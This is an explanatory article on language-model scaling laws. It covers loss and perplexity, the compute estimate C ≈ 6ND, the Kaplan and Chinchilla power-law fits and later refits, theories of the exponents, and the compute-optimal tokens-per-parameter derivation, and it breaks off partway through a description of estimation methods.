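# Scaling laws for language models: loss, parameters, training tokens, and when loss predicts task performance

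## Loss, perplexity, parameters, tokens and compute

Scaling laws for language models are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain them by training many fairly small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. They then use the curve to predict the error of a model too expensive to train more than once. The two most influential papers on the subject are *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. Both use the same few quantities.

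### Predicting the next token

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). A separate program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", for example, the next word could well be "blue", "green" or "clear", but almost certainly not "refrigerator" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

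The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measures how good these predictions are. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat" with invented probabilities:

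| Token | Probability given to it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 10.01, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.00 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1 would add nothing to the total, and one with a probability of one in a thousand would add 6.9. Most of the loss in the example sentence comes from "dog" and "chased", where many other words would also have fit.

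Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, calls perplexity the average branching factor. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of 50,257 (the size Kaplan and colleagues used) has a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

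Good models differ only slightly in loss or perplexity. On WikiText-103, a standard test text from Wikipedia, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.16 (a loss of 1.97) for their model Chinchilla and 7.75 (a loss of 2.05) for DeepMind's earlier and much larger Gopher. They advise some caution here, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, which could have included parts of the test.

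Validation loss is measured on text held out from the training data, so that a model is not rewarded for memorising. If a model reads each piece of text only once, training loss works almost as well, because every token is new when the model predicts it. Hoffmann and colleagues used training loss for this reason. Researchers can also track loss during a training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model made partway through. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* with Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

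### Why losses with different tokenizers are not comparable

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits text. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer predictions per page, but each one is harder. For example, a model that has learned nothing and assigns every token equal probability has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is 5.5 for a vocabulary of 256 tokens and 11.8 for one of 128,000.

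The usual remedy is to divide the same total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which no tokenizer can change, and to convert nats into bits:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2.

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large open collection of training text, gives the ratio needed for a worked case: the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 produces 0.29335 tokens per byte of that collection. A loss of 2.0 is then 0.29335 × 2.0 ÷ 0.693, or 0.85 bits per byte. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte to store, so a model with this loss could in principle compress it to about a tenth of its size. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer packs more into a token, about 4.57 bytes of English, as Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) note in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. At that rate the same loss of 2.0 comes to only 0.63 bits per byte. (Some of the gap is due to the text and not the tokenizer, since the Pile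 contains a good deal of code and mathematics, which break into shorter tokens.)

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although it is widely described as independent of it. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that differed only in vocabulary size, and found that a vocabulary of around 24,000 gave the lowest bits per byte on English web text. Vocabulary size matters even without training because tokenizers are built from data. They turn common strings of letters into single tokens, so even an untrained model's guesses favour common text. Bits per byte is a sound measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together can encode a text. For comparing models alone, the safest evidence comes from families that share one tokenizer, such as the OPT models.

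### Parameters, training tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is their count. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most parameters are in large matrices stacked in layers. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the count for the standard shape as N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. By this formula, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters.

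The approximation leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers. With 50,257 entries, the table adds about 5 percent to the model just described, but it makes up nearly a third of the total in a model with 12 layers and a width of 768. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) highlights.

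D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. The OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so a trillion tokens is about four terabytes. Like the loss, D depends on the tokenizer, because the same text contains fewer tokens when the tokens are longer.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes (FLOPs, for floating-point operations). It follows from N and D with little more than counting:

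1. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies each weight in a matrix by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass costs about 2N per token.
2. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to small changes. Each matrix requires two calculations here. One finds the effect of the matrix's own weights, so that the algorithm can adjust them. The other finds the effect of the numbers that came into the matrix, which the earlier layers need for their part of the work.
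3. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows matrix by matrix, so the backward pass costs about 4N per token.
4. The sum is 6N per token, and over D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

Running the finished model needs only the forward pass, 2N per token.

The count leaves out attention, the operations by which a transformer compares tokens with one another. Attention compute grows with the length of text the model considers at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds about 5 percent to the forward pass of the 1.5-billion-parameter model above when it handles 1,024 tokens at a time, but at 65,000 tokens it would take more compute than everything else combined. The 6ND estimate is accurate enough for the models in the classic scaling studies. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count, including attention and embeddings,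 for six models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The estimate also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its compute depends on the number of active parameters.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

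C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost 19 years to train Chinchilla. Gopher, which Hoffmann and colleagues set out to beat on the same compute budget, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations. The two models took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. Choosing that ratio is the main practical decision that scaling laws inform.

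### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a × x^(−α), with a and α constant. Its characteristic property is that multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same factor, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln y = ln a − α ln x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Plotted on logarithmic axes, where each equal step stands for a multiplication by ten, a power law is therefore a straight line, and one can extend it with a ruler.

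For models with ample training data, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the parameter count N, with an exponent α of about 0.076. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. From a loss of 4.0, one doubling gives 3.8 and the next gives 3.6. Under this law, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

The straight line must bend somewhere beyond the measured range, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because text is not perfectly predictable and the loss therefore cannot reach zero. Later formulas add a constant for this irreducible loss, so that only the loss above that constant follows power laws.

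### Pretraining and post-training

The training described so far, predicting the next token across a vast and general body of text, is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text. Further stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions or works through problems.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model family of the same name. The institute trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens selected to be rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare it for long documents. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, in reinforcement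 learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded ones, such as those a program found correct. Building the base model took over 90 percent of the project's compute.

Scaling laws like those fitted by Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. cover only pretraining. Post-training has a different goal from predicting ordinary text and can greatly change how a model responds to a question, so pretraining loss measures the base model and is only indirect evidence about the assistant made from it.

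### Scoring a base model on tasks

People usually want a model to answer questions, solve problems or write programs, rather than to have a low loss. Researchers test these abilities on downstream tasks, which they score in two main ways.

The first compares likelihoods. Each question comes with a list of possible answers, and the one the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two forms of this with a school question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists all four answers under the letters A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze form, the prompt shows only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of each answer's full text. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, since every extra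 token lowers the probability of the whole, so evaluators often divide the log-probability by the answer's length.

The question format can affect a score more than the choice of model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several base models in both the cloze and letter formats on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing yields about 25 percent. Mistral-7B scored 50 percent in the cloze format and 72 percent with letters. Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, scored 40 percent in the cloze format and 26 percent with letters, barely above chance. Falcon evidently had some of the knowledge but could not use the letter format.

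The other way is to let the model write an answer and check it. This is closer to real use, but a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best tools for recognising when two wordings are equivalent are the models being tested. Evaluators therefore prefer tasks that a program can check, either by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the code that the model wrote. Small models fail nearly all of these tasks, which leaves little to measure. For experiments at that scale, Ettinger and colleagues compute the bits per byte of the correct answer, a form of task loss that can improve long before the model gets any answers right.

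Both kinds of score differ from loss. A likelihood comparison also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If these rise along with the right option's, the loss on the right answer falls but the score stays the same.

The first remaining question is how much extra parameters and extra tokens each reduce the loss, and what mix of them is best for a given amount of compute. The second is whether models with the same loss do about equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less.

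## How loss depends on model size and training data

### Kaplan et al.: one limiting resource at a time

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws relating loss to parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C), each for when the other resources are plentiful. To isolate the effect of parameters, they trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters nearly to convergence on their full dataset of about 23 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one architecture on fractions of that dataset, down to 22 million tokens, and ended each run when its test loss stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget.

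| Limiting resource | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.95 |
| Training data | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.94 |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss × 0.97 |

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each large constant is the input value at which its formula would give a loss of 1. The constants depend on the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

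Most real runs are short of both parameters and data, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. With unlimited data, D_c/D vanishes and the law for parameters alone returns. With unlimited parameters, what remains is a law for data alone. Kaplan and colleagues chose the form partly for these limits and partly because a change of tokenizer should be able to rescale every loss by a common factor. Their last reason, which they call more speculative, is that overfitting on a large dataset should shrink in proportion to 1/D. That is why N has an exponent inside the brackets and D has none.

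Because the formula raises the whole sum to a power, the benefit of adding parameters depends on the amount of data. By this formula, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.41 with 22 billion training tokens, but only by 0.06 with 220 million, because the larger model has too little text to learn from.

### The additive law

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this with a plain sum:

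L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D now counts tokens that the model reads essentially once, whereas in the coupled formula it was the size of a dataset that the model could read repeatedly. (For models that always see fresh text, Kaplan and colleagues had also used a sum, with training steps in place of tokens.)

The three terms come from comparing three predictors. An ideal predictor would assign every possible next token its true probability, and its loss is E, the irreducible loss. E should equal the text's entropy per token, a measure of its inherent unpredictability, so it depends on the kind of text and the tokenizer. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the further loss of the transformer produced by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

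Any loss can be split this way, but the formula also assumes that the terms are power laws and that the data term does not depend on N. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the second assumption with results from optimisation theory, where convergence speed often does not depend on the number of parameters. The theory they cite suggests exponents of about 1/2 for both terms, at least in simpler settings, but their fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens.

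The constants used from here on are those of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who work at the research group Epoch AI and refitted the law to 240 of the original runs, reconstructed from a published figure:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

An irreducible loss of 1.8172 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.2. Doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by 22 percent. Each doubling leaves the other two terms unchanged.

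These exponents are several times larger than those of Kaplan et al., mainly because they describe only the loss above E. Without a floor in the formula, the fitted exponent also has to account for the flattening of the total loss curve. In the refit, the exponent in the data term is 0.3658 throughout, but for a very large model, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes falls from 0.135 at 1 billion tokens to 0.057 at 23 billion. The data exponent of Kaplan et al., 0.095, lies between these two slopes.

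### Gopher, Chinchilla and a 13-billion-parameter model

The formula shows how differently two models can arrive at similar losses. The figures below are calculations from the fit, not measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
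| Hypothetical model | 13 billion | 10.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.146 | 0.036 | 2.00 |

(The calculated 1.97 applies to the kind of text on which Hoffmann and colleagues trained. That Chinchilla's measured loss on WikiText-103 was also 1.97 is a coincidence.)

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from how few tokens it was trained on. Ten times as many parameters would lower its loss by 0.03, while ten times as many tokens would lower it by 0.075. Chinchilla's size term is 0.03 higher than Gopher's, but its data term is lower by almost twice that amount.

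The 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10 trillion training tokens, or roughly 800 per parameter, to match Gopher's loss. Gopher's loss exceeds E by 0.182, and the smaller model's size term is fixed at 0.146, which leaves 0.036 for the data term. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.036 gives the token count. Training would take about 60 percent more compute than Gopher's, but the model would be less than one-twentieth the size.

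Training on more tokens can make up for a model's small size only to a point. With unlimited data, the 13-billion-parameter model's loss would approach 1.96. It could just match Chinchilla, but it would need about 300 trillion tokens to do so. A model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters could never match Gopher, because its size term alone would exceed Gopher's size and data terms combined.

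The 10 trillion figure is a rough estimate. The largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used about 320 billion tokens, so all three cases extrapolate in parameters, tokens or both. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the constants greatly changes the estimated number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, at full precision, give 2.3 trillion tokens for the same match. The predicted losses are more stable. The original constants give 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, within about 0.05 of the refit.

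### The missing interaction between size and data

In the additive law, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.44, whether the model is trained on a billion tokens or a trillion. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the gain from extra parameters changes as the data grow, is zero for any sum of a function of N and a function of D.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Skaling* (2026) on two grids of training runs. The published Farseer grid has 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. On the Farseer runs, they estimated the mixed derivative without assuming any scaling law, by fitting a small curved surface to the runs around each point. It was nonzero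 across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that increasing N and D together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains.

The additive law fits well in the middle of such a grid and worst at the corners, where a large model has little data or a small model has a lot. Besiroglu and colleagues had similarly excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicted.

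Videau and colleagues' remedy is one more parameter, an exponent k around the sum:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the additive law. With k below 1, the loss falls faster as the sum in the brackets gets smaller. Extra data shrink that sum, so the same increase in parameters then lowers the loss by more. This restores the interaction in Kaplan et al.'s formula while keeping the irreducible loss and a free exponent for each resource. Adding a term with N and D multiplied together would be simpler, but the term would have to be negative to match the measured interaction, and the formula could then predict a higher loss for a larger model.

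On the two full grids the fitted k was 0.41 and 0.31. Videau and colleagues then compared both laws on runs left out of the fit, by the average error as a percentage of the measured loss:

| Runs to predict | Farseer, additive | Farseer, with k | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
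| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

An error of 2 percent on a loss of 2.0 is 0.04, which is more than the calculated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so these differences matter. The largest improvement, from 5.17 to 0.70 percent, comes from only three runs, and the two laws do about equally well on the seven comparable Farseer runs. The evidence for k is stronger in the two middle rows, which cover 142 runs in total. A nine-parameter law tested alongside had larger errors in most of these comparisons, so extra flexibility alone does not explain the gain, although that law is also harder to fit.

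The interaction varies between sets of runs. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, k was about 0.77 and the two laws predicted about equally well, so the additive refit is still a fair summary of those runs. Videau and colleagues suspect that training settings account for part of the difference. They tuned the learning rate and batch size to each combination of N and D, and note that poorly tuned runs could hide an interaction. The choice of law also affects the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters at large budgets.

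### How well the irreducible loss is known

No one has trained a model large enough for its loss to level off, so E is always extrapolated, and its value depends heavily on the formula. Videau and colleagues obtained an E of 0.45 on the Farseer runs with the additive law and 0.03 with the exponent k. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, obtained 1.54 on runs from the same grid when they fixed both exponents at 1/3 and left out the 80 runs with the highest losses.

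A value of 0.03 would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, but Videau and colleagues do not interpret it that way. A slowly falling curve with a low floor looks much like a quickly falling curve with a high floor over the measured range, so different combinations of k and E can predict nearly the same losses.

Estimates of E from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs are closer together, at 1.69 in the original fit, 1.82 in the refit, 1.76 with exponents of 1/3 and 1.85 with the exponent k. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the refit value, which reflects only the scatter of the runs and assumes the additive form is correct. Comparing models' losses is safer than estimating how close a model is to the limit, because E cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

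### Power laws inherited from the data

Researchers have not settled why the loss follows power laws or what sets the exponents. If the exponents come from the structure of text, training on different text could make the loss fall more steeply. If they come from the network and how it learns, better text would lower the coefficients A and B but not change the exponents.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, describe the popular view that the power laws are already present in the data. The best-known example is Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and models learn the common ones first. If a model has room for a number of skills proportional to N, its remaining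 loss comes from the rarer skills. Their combined frequency falls as N^−a, so the loss follows a power law whose exponent comes directly from the data.

Such arguments show that power laws in the data are one possible cause of power-law scaling. But Barkeshli and colleagues also found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks over graphs, where the data had no explicit power law. In one mathematical example from *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the data follow an exact power law, but the slowly learned directions matter so little to the task that the error from them falls faster than any power law. In other examples from the paper, power-law scaling appears without a power law in the data. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) adds that different statistical or computational limits can produce similar-looking power laws, so the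 shape of a curve is weak evidence for any one mechanism.

A more demanding test is to predict an exponent from measurements of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the effect of data. Their argument has three steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−b. A sample of D tokens has statistical noise of about D^−1/2, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)).
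2. The more preceding text a predictor can use, the less uncertain the next token is. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^−g.
3. Putting the usable distance from step 1 into step 2 gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^−(g/(2b)).

The argument assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this of deep networks but not of shallow ones. They measured b and g on TinyStories, a set of generated children's stories, and on Wikipedia articles, then trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on each. The predicted slopes matched the measured ones well, particularly for models with long contexts, and no constant had been adjusted to fit the learning curves. (Counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so they estimated g from a trained model's own losses.)

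Liu and Gore put the exponents predicted this way at 0.14 to 0.19, about half of the refit's 0.3658. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) object that Cagnetta and colleagues' data analysis ignores the irreducible loss. Leaving out that loss makes a fitted exponent smaller, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues, so the omission could explain part of the gap.

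### The claim of a universal exponent of one third

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive a power law without assuming one in the data. Their starting point is the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the possible tokens into probabilities. Language often calls for peaked distributions, with most of the probability on a few tokens, and the softmax produces these only if the scores are far apart. Let s be the spread of the scores. Early in training, the model learns which tokens to favour. In the simplified one-layer model that they analyse, what remains after that is mainly to increase s. While s is large but still well short of its target, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s, and its slope is therefore proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent moves s at a rate proportional to the slope:

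ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ t, s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

Here, time t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. When training makes one pass over the data, t is roughly proportional to D, so the exponent for data is also 1/3.

To test the prediction, they measured the loss of checkpoints from Pythia, an open family of models, and fitted a power law plus a constant to each model's loss curve. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes coincided once the constants were subtracted. Liu and Gore later reported exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four of these models.

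The evidence for the mechanism is less consistent. In Pythia, the spread of the output scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling with the same exponent. Within a year of the original proposal, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore instead placed the bottleneck in attention, which uses its own softmax to weight earlier tokens, and kept the same predicted exponent. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's raw scores, so the output softmax played no part in training. The spread of the output scores levelled off, but in some attention heads the spread kept growing at roughly the one-third rate, and the late part of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3.

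Liu and Gore combine two further arguments about model size. A network represents more features than its width has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and add a loss proportional to 1/width. Layers that do similar work average out each other's errors, leaving a loss proportional to 1/depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), because N is proportional to depth × width². The size term therefore falls as N^(−1/3). A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the evidence for the width argument is a fitted exponent of 0.91 in open models, and that a matching exponent does not identify the cause of the loss throughout the network.

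Liu and Gore's fits give the claim mixed support. When they let the exponents vary, they got 0.34 for data, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, after removing the ten runs with the fewest tokens. They got 0.35 for data and 0.30 for parameters from the Farseer runs, with a standard error of only 0.01 for parameters. They had dropped 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as undertrained, choosing the cutoff that minimized the uncertainty of a fit with the exponents fixed at 1/3. Videau and colleagues held out the largest models and longest runs instead of those with the highest losses, and their additive fit gave exponents of 0.27 for parameters and 0.24 for data.

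Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory could be right, with the statistics of language setting the exponent early in training and the softmax setting it later. This would fit both Cagnetta and colleagues' small experiments and the steeper curves of large models. It would also justify excluding undertrained runs, though it makes the claim harder to refute until someone can predict where the later stage begins.

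The measured exponent also depends on the formula used to fit it, because formulas treat the interaction between N and D differently. In Videau and colleagues' formula, the loss above the floor falls with exponent k × α in N when data is unlimited, and with exponent k × β in D when parameters are unlimited. Their fitted values are 0.13 and 0.16 on Farseer, and 0.23 and 0.20 on SK-Grid, all well below 1/3. Liu and Gore use an additive formula and treat interactions as small corrections that should fade in large, well-trained models. Runs that agree with 1/3 under the additive formula therefore do not establish it as a constant of language models.

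## How the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter is found

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as many tokens. Finding the best split takes a few lines of calculus if the constants of the loss formula are known. Measuring those constants is harder, and the most influential estimate contained an error that Besiroglu and colleagues found two years later.

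### Minimising the loss on a fixed budget

The task is to minimise L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β subject to 6ND = C. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the solution, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, set out the derivation:

1. The budget and the model size determine the number of tokens, D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β. As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises.
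2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero, so αA/N^(α+1) = βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1). Multiplying both sides by N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β.
4. Taking the root gives N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).
5. The tokens follow from the budget: D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, where b = α/(α+β) = 1 − a.

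Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the size term by about α percent, and the matching 1 percent cut in tokens raises the data term by about β percent. At the optimum these two changes cancel, which gives the second equation in step 2. If the exponents are nearly equal, the two terms must also be nearly equal at the optimum. Gopher's size term was 0.050 and its data term was 0.132, so it had too many parameters and too few tokens.

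Videau and colleagues raise the sum to a power k, which does not change this algebra because raising a sum to a positive power leaves its minimum in the same place. Fitting k affects the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter only by changing the fitted values of the other constants.

Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

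If α equals β, the exponent is zero and the ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. In Besiroglu et al.'s refit, α is 0.3478 and β is 0.3658, so the exponent is −0.025, and ten times as much compute lowers the best ratio by about 6 percent. The best ratio falls from about 22 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ operations to 16 at 10²⁶. Because it changes so slowly, people can quote a single number, usually 20, for budgets of very different sizes.

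Hoffmann and colleagues took Gopher's training compute to be 5.76 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the 6ND estimate. With the refitted constants, the calculation for this budget is:

- αA = 167.6 and βB = 762.9, so G = (167.6/762.9)^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196.
- a = 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126.
- C/6 = 9.6 × 10²², so N_opt = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰, or 72 billion parameters.
- D_opt = 9.6 × 10²² / (7.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.33 × 10¹², or 1.33 trillion tokens.

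That is 18 tokens per parameter. The calculated loss is 1.974, with a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.077.

### How flat the optimum is

At a fixed compute budget, raising the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of five multiplies the tokens by √5 and divides the parameters by √5. The next table applies the refit to several such splits of Gopher's budget. The last column shows how much of the budget is wasted, meaning how much less compute an optimal split would need to reach the same loss.

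| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the optimum | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (10 times too few) | 228 billion | 0.42 trillion | 0.014 | 37% |
| 3.7 (5 times too few) | 162 billion | 0.59 trillion | 0.007 | 20% |
| 9.2 (2 times too few) | 102 billion | 0.94 trillion | 0.001 | 4% |
| 18 | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0 | 0% |
| 37 (2 times too many) | 51 billion | 1.88 trillion | 0.001 | 4% |
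| 92 (5 times too many) | 32 billion | 2.97 trillion | 0.006 | 20% |
| 184 (10 times too many) | 23 billion | 4.20 trillion | 0.013 | 37% |

A tokens-per-parameter ratio five times too high or too low raises the loss by about 0.0065, or a third of one percent. Near the minimum, this increase grows roughly with the square of the error in the ratio, measured on a logarithmic scale, so small errors barely raise the loss. The same error looks larger when expressed as wasted compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. By this measure, Gopher, at about one token per parameter, wasted about half of its compute.

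The penalty is nearly the same in both directions. The model with 92 tokens per parameter has about the same loss as the one with 3.7 but a fifth as many parameters, so it takes much less compute to run. This is the main reason developers overtrain.

The loss is nearly flat around the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and halving or doubling the ratio changes it by about 0.001. Model size therefore doesn't have to be chosen precisely, but the best ratio is hard to measure because small differences in training settings can easily change the loss by as much.

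### Three methods for estimating the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents a and b in three ways, using more than 400 training runs in total.

The first method uses whole training curves. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Smoothing and interpolating each run's loss curve gave its loss at any amount of compute up to the end of the run. At each of 1,500 compute values, the paper finds the run with the lowest loss and records its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. These points form the lower envelope of the loss curves. Power laws in compute fitted to these sizes and token counts had exponents of a = 0.50 for parameters and b = 0.50 for tokens.

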